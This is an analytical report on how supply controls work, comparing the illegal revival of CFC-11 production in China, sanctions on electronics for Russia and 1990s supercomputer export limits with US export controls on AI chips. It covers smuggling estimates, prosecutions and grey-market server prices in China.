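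The substitute also has to be easy to buy. By 2010, Mexican groups had built heroin delivery services in American suburbs and rural areas. Customers could phone in an order and meet a driver, so someone who had lost access to OxyContin didn't need to visit an unfamiliar street market. Differences in heroin's availability could explain why combined opioid deaths slowed in states with high oxycodone use and little heroin, but not in states with plenty of both.

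Casual users can often go without, but dependent users face withdrawal and may accept a drug they would once have refused. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* describes people turning to heroin as their dependence and tolerance grew and pills became scarce. Evans and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of Americans who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever tried heroin. Household surveys miss many heroin users, but the figure suggests a shortage affects most casual users very differently from the dependent minority.

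When a shortage is brief, users may wait, cut down or use what they have stored, and suppliers have little time to develop an alternative. A long shortage could keep a generation from starting to use the drug, but it also gives sellers time to find new products and customers. After the OxyContin reformulation, the second effect seems to have been larger. The old pill never came back, and the estimated number of extra deaths was still rising seven years later.

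Governments can influence what people switch to by making treatment available before they restrict a drug. Patients who can get methadone or buprenorphine have a much safer substitute than street heroin. The United States and Canada tightened controls on prescription opioids without expanding treatment for pain and addiction to match, so many dependent patients were left with only illegal sellers.

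## What happened when other manufactured goods were controlled?

Legal substitutes also mattered when governments banned CFC-11, a gas used to cool large buildings and make insulating foam. Foam makers could switch to permitted chemicals, but some in China went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Emissions rose for several years, then fell sharply after the Chinese government cracked down. Export controls on electronics for Russia and 1990s controls on powerful computers are more like controls on AI chips, but their effects are much harder to measure.

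### The return of CFC-11

CFC-11 damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries stopped making it for most uses in 1996, and the rest of the world had to stop by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still contained a large stock of the gas. Scientists expected emissions to fall as this stock slowly leaked away.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that.

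Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions from measurements like these, but nobody can make a similar estimate for cocaine. The method works because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the globe. For example, if natural processes destroy 90,000 tonnes of it in a year but the total in the atmosphere falls by only 25,000 tonnes, people must have released 65,000 tonnes.

Montzka and his colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase, but they couldn't explain why the gap in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases, many of them from eastern Asia. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak twice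 as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The team concluded that someone was making CFC-11 again.

In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They found that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to UNEP's *Annex II*, a UN summary of what experts told the treaty's members. The region accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of its extra gas came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because few other regions have suitable monitoring stations.

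### Why foam makers went back to it

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, obtained evidence in 2018 that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. Companies told the group that CFC-11 made better foam and was typically about $150 a tonne cheaper, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. One factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, "just for show" during inspections. The companies' suppliers reportedly moved production sites often to avoid the authorities.

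The treaty may have encouraged this trade. HCFC-141b, the substitute for CFC-11, also harms the ozone layer, and countries were phasing it out, which made it scarcer and more expensive. UNEP reports that foam makers could easily go back to CFC-11, so controlling the substitute gave them a reason to break the older ban.

The experts estimated that the extra emissions required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2017. That is far more than the increase in emissions, because most of the gas stays inside the foam at first. At $150 a tonne, using CFC-11 would have saved all the foam makers together only $6 million to $10.5 million a year. It also made better foam, but a modest increase in the risk of punishment might still have made the legal chemical the better choice.

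### Did enforcement end the trade?

China carried out nationwide inspections in 2018 and 2019. In the summer of 2019, officials inspected 656 businesses in 11 provinces, demolished one illegal production site and found 16 businesses using CFC-11, according to EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021). They also visited all 16 companies that made carbon tetrachloride, which producers most likely used to make CFC-11, and installed equipment to track their output in real time.

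Inspectors found very little illegal CFC-11. *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2018 campaign seized 29.9 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent of the lower estimate of annual production. Only 10 of the 1,172 companies inspected in one part of the foam supply chain had used the gas.

CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, roughly their level before the rise. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, thought enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably responsible. The pandemic can't have caused the drop, because emissions had already fallen by the end of 2019. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global decline, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 90 per cent.

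Falling demand for foam is also an unlikely cause, since EIA describes Chinese demand as growing fast. However, there is no good price series for illegal CFC-11 to show how much harder it became to buy. Some foam makers may have switched because the legal chemicals became better value.

The timing of the decline also makes it harder to credit the inspections. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) examined two gases that escape when factories make CFC-11. Emissions of these gases from eastern China fell one to two years before emissions of CFC-11 did, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Scientists didn't publish their discovery until May 2018, so some producers may have cut back before the crackdown began. Park and colleagues say only that reporting and later action by Chinese industry and government "perhaps"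 prevented a serious delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Liu and colleagues question how much new production there was. They argue that earlier studies made poor assumptions about how long buildings last and what happens to foam after demolition. In their model, old products alone could have released 26,000 to 56,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018. The top of that range is close to measured emissions of 69,000 tonnes (±10,000). Their argument fits the fact that inspectors found no large illegal factory, which UN experts had considered one of the most likely sources.

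Old foam probably explains some of the emissions, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of about a quarter in a single year, and it doesn't explain why gases associated with production rose and fell. The most likely explanation is that illegal production was substantial and enforcement helped to end it, although producers may have started to leave the trade earlier.

The crackdown could do little about foam already installed. Montzka and colleagues estimated that by the start of 2020, illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank of CFC-11 held in foam and other products, and this gas will leak for many years. Even so, Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, expect the extra emissions up to 2019 to delay the global recovery of the ozone layer by only 0.4 to 1.3 years.

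More recent measurements suggest that illegal production has not returned in China on a large scale. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, have continued to fall. Illegal production would be harder to detect elsewhere. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that the main monitoring network has too few stations to measure emissions of another industrial gas, HFC-23, from India, Russia or parts of China outside the east. If someone made CFC-11 in one of these places, scientists might notice the global increase without being able to say where it came from.

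### Electronics for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of chips and other electronic parts that Russian arms makers use. Many of these parts also go into cars and household appliances. They remained legal in most of the world, so Russian buyers could look for a reseller in a country that hadn't joined the sanctions.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, found that Western exports to countries such as Armenia and Kyrgyzstan rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, particularly exports of sanctioned goods, a sign that goods were being rerouted to Russia. Traders in mainland China and Hong Kong became Russia's main source of electronics.

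In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used Russian customs records to track the goods that the allies considered most important on the battlefield. Russia imported about $8.8 billion of these goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent less than before the invasion.

But the quantity of imports can fall much more than their value. In 2025, economists at the Bank of Finland reported that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices for the same kinds of goods rose by only 9 per cent for other customers. If Russia's spending fell by 10 per cent while prices rose by 87 per cent, it would have received about half as many goods. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and periods. Average prices can also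 rise because customers order better products.

Higher prices may not have reduced weapons production much. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $10,000 of restricted electronics. If the price of those parts rises by 87 per cent, the missile costs less than 1 per cent more. Delays and faulty parts could hurt production more, but customs data don't measure either.

It is also unclear how far Chinese products have replaced Western ones. In 2024, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that China was supplying about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics. That figure doesn't distinguish chips that Chinese companies designed and made from Western-brand chips that Chinese traders resold. The difference matters because Western governments can pressure a Western manufacturer's distributors but have much less influence over a Chinese manufacturer.

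Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers rely on commercial copies of its customs records or on what its trading partners report. Neither source includes smuggled goods. If a trader declares that a shipment is going to Kazakhstan and then sends it to Russia, the exporting country's figures will wrongly record it as an export to Kazakhstan. Traders can also misdescribe goods on customs forms, and even an accurate form may use a category that covers both cheap and advanced chips.

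Even perfect customs data wouldn't fully settle whether the controls created a shortage. Russian arms makers needed many more parts after the invasion, so imports could have returned to their old level while factories were still short of them. Researchers would also need to know how many parts the factories wanted and how long they waited for them.

### Powerful computers in the 1990s

The United States had restricted computer exports since the Cold War because other countries could use powerful machines to design nuclear weapons or break codes. By the early 1990s, ordinary computers were improving so quickly that they kept exceeding the limits officials had set for supercomputers.

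The government therefore asked where it should set the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study, argued that a government can control only computers above a certain level of performance, and that this level rises as ordinary machines improve.

Performance mattered because of how companies sold the machines. A few manufacturers made the largest computers, sold them directly to customers, installed them and often maintained them for years, so they knew where each one was. Smaller computers were easy to move, and dealers sold them in large numbers. A customer could also buy a modest system and add processors later, so its power when sold wasn't a reliable guide to its eventual power.

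Suppose a government restricts computers more than 16 times as powerful as the best machine anyone can buy from a dealer. If dealers' machines double in power every 18 months, they reach the limit in six years. Officials then have to raise the limit or try to control a mass-market product. Raising it keeps the controlled machines well ahead of ordinary ones, but a foreign weapons laboratory can still get more computing power each year.

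Goodman and his colleagues also argued that a control has a purpose only if important military work requires more computing power than uncontrollable machines can provide. Officials measured that power in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). The Stanford study, as summarised in 1998 by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already too widely available to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American national security applications ran at about 7,000 Mtops or at 10,000 and above, so controls still had a purpose, though the gap between what these applications required and what uncontrollable machines could provide was shrinking.

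The government relaxed the controls in January 1996 and set different limits for different groups of countries. In a group that included China and Russia, exporters needed a licence for computers above 7,000 Mtops if the customer was civilian and above 2,000 if the customer was military. By January 2001, the government had raised the limit for these countries to 85,000, and a year later it announced an increase to 190,000. The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

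Users also learned to connect many ordinary computers into a cluster that could share a large calculation. This made a limit on each machine less useful, because someone could build a powerful system from computers that were each below the limit. Clusters weren't perfect substitutes for a supercomputer, because their processors took longer to exchange data, which slowed some tasks.

Some restricted computers also reached prohibited users. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and was fined $8.5 million. The controls could fail even when the seller was part of a large, well-known company, but the prosecution also gave other manufacturers a reason to check their customers.

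None of this shows how much the controls slowed foreign weapons programmes. The General Accounting Office criticised the Stanford study for providing too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and for not assessing what countries of concern could do with them. The government's decision to raise the limits doesn't prove the machines were uncontrollable either, because it had commercial reasons as well as technical ones. American computer makers wanted to sell more abroad.

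### When a control can have a large effect

The conditions that favour enforcement in drug markets were present to very different degrees in these three cases.

| Condition | CFC-11 | Electronics for Russia | Powerful computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | 16 Chinese makers of the main ingredient | Many manufacturers and resellers | Few makers of the largest machines |
| Cost of replacing lost goods | Low | Low for most parts | High |
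| Substitutes | Legal chemicals | Similar parts from other makers | Clusters and newer ordinary machines |
| Detectability | Air samples reveal total emissions | Customs records with large gaps | Makers knew where large machines were |

Good substitutes helped the ban on CFC-11 but weakened the controls on Russia and on supercomputers. The treaty's purpose was to stop people releasing a harmful gas, and builders could insulate houses with other foam instead. The controls on Russia aim to stop it from building weapons, so a Chinese chip that works just as well in a missile defeats their purpose. A cluster that could do a supercomputer's job likewise defeated the purpose of the supercomputer controls.

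Controls also worked better when the sellers' own government cooperated. Chinese officials could enter the factories that made carbon tetrachloride and watch what left them. The United States can't inspect a trader in Hong Kong in the same way, and the Chinese government hasn't joined the sanctions on Russia. American officials had more control over supercomputers because several of the leading manufacturers were American. That advantage shrank as less specialised machines became powerful enough to replace supercomputers.

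Researchers can judge the CFC-11 ban better than the other two controls because they can measure the gas without relying on what sellers admit. They have no equivalent record of how much computing power foreign weapons laboratories had in the 1990s, or how many chips Russian arms makers have been unable to buy. Without such records, a control that caused long delays could look like a failure because some goods got through.

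## Have export controls made AI chips scarcer in China?

The evidence on AI chips is better than the evidence on the supercomputers of the 1990s, because researchers have estimated how many restricted chips reached China and can compare Chinese prices with American ones. Smugglers seem to have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips through 2025, and by the end of that year the best servers cost only a little more in China than in the United States. During 2026, the Chinese price of one leading server rose more than fivefold and some dealers ran out.

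### The controls up to April 2025

The United States first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began controlling all advanced chips with certain characteristics. These included the best products of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia then made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly and so stayed within the limits. The department tightened its rules in October 2023 to cover those versions.

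Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for it too. The United States lifted that restriction three months later, but China then limited H20 imports.

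Every tightening of the rules also gave people a new reason to smuggle. According to a Financial Times investigation, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, at least $1 billion worth of banned chips reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. Smuggling slowed when Nvidia announced that licences were coming, so some of the smuggled chips were probably replacing legal purchases of the weaker H20.

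### Why chips should be easier to control than drugs

Every smuggled Nvidia chip started as a legal product from one of a handful of factories, because nobody can make an advanced AI chip in a hidden laboratory. A smuggler has to get it from Nvidia, a company that builds servers, or one of their customers. By contrast, if police arrest a methamphetamine cook, someone else can learn the recipe.

Chips are also expensive to replace and fairly easy to identify. Companies usually buy them in servers that hold eight chips, weigh over 100 kilograms and carry serial numbers. A data centre with thousands of chips will have regular failures, and Nvidia refuses to repair or support servers smuggled into China.

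These advantages are smaller than they look. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished systems to data centres and cloud companies. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the company could see very little of what happened after its direct customers resold a system. Chips are also small enough to carry. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) describes a Chinese student who took six through Singapore customs for $600.

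Selling the chips inside China isn't a crime, so a grey market has developed in which dealers resell them outside Nvidia's authorised channels and advertise them on ordinary social media. Unlike a street cocaine dealer, a chip dealer in Shenzhen doesn't need to charge extra for the risk of prison. American enforcement therefore has to focus almost entirely on the people who buy chips abroad and ship them to China.

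### How many chips reached China?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had imported legally or produced domestically roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If so, the smuggled share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the range and 57 per cent at the top.

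Epoch AI reached its estimate in two ways. In the first, it added up all the diversion cases from 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Assuming 150,000 H100-equivalents from the listed cases reached China, the total would be about 190,000 if those cases were four-fifths of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were a quarter, and 1.5 million if they were a tenth.

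Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI uses a median estimate of about 25 per cent, with a likely range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. It took the median partly from research finding that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and about 33 per cent of corporate fraud. These are better comparisons than drug seizures, because investigators who catch a chip smuggler can often find earlier shipments in company records.

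In the second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of resellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, most of them handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then added chips that buyers imported without a dealer, which it thought made up about 18 per cent of the total. The volume per seller is the weakest part of this calculation, because the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom.

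The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two methods' simulation results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined range is narrower than either method's own, which is justified only if their errors have different causes. Both methods rely on some of the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

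The resale method also borrows from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the central figures.

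| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The three estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried newer models. It assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's powerful B200s and B300s. All three estimates share data and methods, so their agreement on the number of chips is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

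CNAS also checked more directly by searching three Chinese online marketplaces, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can easily advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Nobody now seriously disputes that AI chips were smuggled into China on a large scale. In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026, he acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were taking computers with restricted chips into China, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in government records covering just six months and thought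 its count almost certainly understated the total.

### How many would China have bought without controls?

Even if smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, the controls may have kept out many more. To judge the controls' effect, researchers would need to know how much computing power China would have had without them. No independent estimate of this seems to exist, but rough calculations are possible.

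The controls affected even legal trade, because they left Chinese companies with a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese customers spent $18 billion on it and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In one smuggling case that Epoch AI lists, 5,600 H100s had a manufacturer's price of $140 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, $18 billion would have bought 720,000 H100s. On these purchases alone, Chinese companies may therefore have got 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents because of the controls, nearly as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers supplied in two years.

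That calculation probably overstates the loss. The H20 had fast memory, so it was better at running trained AI models than its raw computing power suggests. Nvidia also couldn't make enough H100s for everyone who wanted them, so Chinese orders would have had to compete with American ones.

Huang gave a much larger figure in 2025, when he said that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Epoch AI's figures for the servers in the largest smuggling case imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so $50 billion would buy about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers brought in an estimated 480,000 in 2025, about a sixth of that.

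Huang wanted the government to relax the controls, so he had reason to emphasise Nvidia's lost business. His figure may also include money that would have gone to Chinese chipmakers anyway. But the conclusion would hold unless his figure were far too high. Even if smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, China's entire stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, equal to one year's purchases at Huang's figure.

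China also had little AI computing power for the size of its economy. Epoch AI says smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, so China had about 9 per cent of the total. Its economy is about a sixth of the world's. The comparison is crude, because Chinese companies might have invested less than American ones even without the controls. Still, the controls probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, despite extensive smuggling.

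### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Most of the evidence about large smuggling operations comes from criminal charges that courts had not yet tested when the reports appeared.

| Case | Scale | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | $390 million of servers | Three people charged, early 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
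| Janford Realtor, United States | Hundreds of chips | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Supermicro employees and contractor | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | $300 million of chips | Arrested, October 2026 |

The Hao Global case has the firmest evidence. The company's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted that between October 2024 and May 2025 he and others had exported or tried to export restricted chips with false shipping papers. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that more than $50 million in payments for the scheme came from China. Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, but those charges were only allegations.

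Even the $160 million total in Hsu's guilty plea includes attempted exports, so chips worth that much may not have reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having arrived, based on the plea agreement. Those chips account for less than 1 per cent of the computing power in its list of cases, so almost all of the list consists of allegations.

The Supermicro case accounts for half of the list. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accused one of its co-founders, another employee and a contractor of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. They allegedly used false documents and deceived inspectors. Supermicro responded that the alleged conduct broke company policy, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

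The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, went to China. That figure covers only April and May 2025, and the prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. If only $510 million worth did, its central estimate is probably too high.

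The other large entry in Epoch AI's list is based on a gap in chip counts, not a criminal case. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

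Large front companies may leave signs that sellers could notice. The front company in the Supermicro case would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre space for its servers, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. American officials think Nvidia should have asked more questions. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a "red flag".

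It isn't clear who ended up with most of the smuggled chips. In 2024, Semafor thought the quantities were too small for a technology giant but enough for start-ups and research institutes. By late 2025, more important developers may have been using them. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, was developing a new model with smuggled chips.

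### What a server costs in China

AI chips sold at a large premium in China soon after the first export controls. In June 2023, The Japan Times (2023) found two vendors in Shenzhen selling Nvidia's A100 chip for $20,000, twice the usual price. In July 2025, a server with eight B200 chips cost about 50 per cent more in China than in the United States.

The best price series covers servers with eight B300 chips, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025. The first two rows below come from a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. The June price comes from the Financial Times, via Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The December price comes from the South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

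| Date | Price in China | In dollars | American price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan | About $570,000 | About $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | About $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2–2.8 |
| Early December 2026 | About 22 million yuan | About $3 million | $550,000–1.2 million | 2.5–5.5 |

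In late 2025, China's 13 per cent sales tax could account for nearly all of the premium. A company with $570,000 and the right contacts could buy the newest server for about what an American company paid, regardless of how the controls had affected the total number of chips in China.

A year later the same server was much harder to get. Resellers told the South China Morning Post that delivery took several weeks or longer. One in Shenzhen had long since run out of B300 servers and could offer only older models, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). Even servers with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled in price, to as much as 600,000 yuan by the middle of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

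Buyers also get less for their money because Nvidia provides no support for restricted servers. Buying these servers is legal in China, but many Chinese technology companies avoid owning them for fear of US sanctions.

The latest prices are the least certain, because they are mostly asking prices and nobody knows how many buyers pay that much. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports offers of up to $3.4 million. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* describes similar offers, but notes that the newspaper that found the listings couldn't verify them. People in the trade warned that many sellers were middlemen or scammers. The American price in December is also uncertain. Third-party listings cited by the South China Morning Post run from $770,000 to $1.2 million, while Hindustan Times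 gives about $550,000.

### Enforcement or demand?

AI companies everywhere wanted more chips in 2026, which could have raised prices in China without any change in enforcement. Comparing Chinese and American prices helps to separate the effect of enforcement from that of demand, because worldwide demand should affect prices in both countries.

Between late 2025 and April 2026, the American price rose by 10 per cent. The same percentage rise would have taken the Chinese price from 4 million yuan to 4.4 million, but it reached 7 million, so most of the increase must have had a cause specific to China. The same is true over the whole year, even using the highest American price, $1.2 million. Matching that rise from $500,000 would have taken the Chinese price to 9.6 million yuan, less than half of what sellers were asking in December.

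Enforcement is the most obvious explanation for the price rise. Reuters' sources said that B300 prices rose sharply after the authorities put pressure on the grey market, and that the shortage followed the Supermicro charges in March. But they also said prices had been climbing since early in the year. The sources worked in the industry, where anyone selling servers benefits if buyers believe supplies are running out.

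Demand also grew faster in China than elsewhere. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of the text processed by AI models worldwide rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent in the year to March 2026. Three major Chinese developers reported that use of their models had increased as much as six- or sevenfold since December. This growth in demand would have made their chips more valuable even if smugglers had kept delivering as many as before.

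The Chinese government also contributed to the shortage. Its customs service held up chips that the United States had approved for sale, and the two governments couldn't agree on terms for another model, the H200. Buyers who might have accepted these chips had to look for smuggled ones. That part of the increase wasn't due to American enforcement.

A server price in China several times the American one is good evidence that restrictions by one or both governments are binding. If traders could freely ship servers from the United States to China, such a large gap couldn't last, however much Chinese demand grew. This effect of the restrictions is close to the prohibition effect in drug markets. The widening of the gap in 2026 is weaker evidence of the marginal effect, because growing Chinese demand could have widened it without any additional enforcement.

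But smugglers had a strong incentive to meet that demand. In April, someone who bought a server for $550,000 and sold it in China for $1 million made $450,000 before expenses. If smugglers could easily have brought in more servers, competition should have pushed the price back down. It kept rising for at least seven months, which suggests that they had trouble expanding. No one has published an estimate of how many chips they delivered in 2026, so we can't tell whether supply fell or just grew too slowly to meet demand.

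A new American rule on rented computing, which took effect in mid-November, can't explain most of the rise in server prices. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a price of $2.8 million on November 9, a week earlier. Some buyers may have expected the rule, but the price had started rising long before then.

After the rule, the price of renting a B300 rose in China and fell in the United States. The Chinese price rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November, according to one reseller. The US price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Worldwide demand can't easily explain both changes.

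But the comparison exaggerates the effect on China, because the rule also affected the American market. Data centres in Southeast Asia lost Chinese customers and had spare chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale. Some of that capacity became available to Western companies, which would have lowered American rents.

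### Why the price rose so far above cost

Seizures raise the cost of smuggling chips much more than the cost of smuggling cocaine, because chips are expensive to replace. Suppose a smuggler pays $550,000 for each server. He spends about $611,000 for every server he delivers if officers seize 10 per cent of his shipments, and about $687,000 if they seize 20 per cent. The difference, about $76,000, is 14 per cent of the legal price. For cocaine, the same increase in seizures added about 0.3 per cent to the retail price.

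Officers probably seize far less than 10 per cent of smuggled chips. In the investigation that caught Hsu, they seized just over $50 million in chips and cash. If smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 at $18,000 each, the chips were worth about $8.6 billion. The other seizures would have to total around $800 million to bring the share up to 10 per cent.

Losses on this scale can't explain a price of $3 million. If a server costs $550,000 and smugglers have no other expenses, they would break even at $3 million only if they lost 82 per cent of their shipments. Even at an American price of $1.2 million, they would have to lose 60 per cent.

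Compensation for the risk of prison doesn't explain it either. If an organiser who ships 300 servers wants an extra $10 million for risking years in prison, that adds about $33,000 to the price of each server, or 6 per cent of the legal price.

The more likely explanation is that dealers who still have servers can charge whatever the keenest buyers will pay. One trader claimed that people in the business were making around $15 million a month. Profits like these would attract new suppliers to a drug market, but entering the chip trade is harder because a new smuggler has to persuade someone to sell him servers.

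Prosecutions may therefore do more by making legitimate companies cautious than by removing smugglers. A server maker that has seen a competitor's co-founder arrested has good reason to refuse a suspicious order. Nvidia has also become more cautious. It suspended shipments to Megaspeed after Megaspeed stopped Nvidia's inspectors from opening some boxes, and in November 2026 it reportedly asked its partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

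Closing these legal sources resembles the company closures behind the 1995 methamphetamine shortage, which ended when producers found other ingredients. Chip smugglers could look for new front companies in other countries, or buy some of the servers that data centres in Southeast Asia no longer need. A trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected China's remaining supply to run out within two or three months and thought it would then be very hard to bring in more. If he was right, prices should rise further in early 2027, but they should fall if smugglers find new sources.

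### Budgets and location checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, has had very little money for this work. Its whole budget was $191 million as of a June 2025 CNAS report, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. At December 2026 asking prices, the requested increase of $122 million would buy about 40 smuggled servers.

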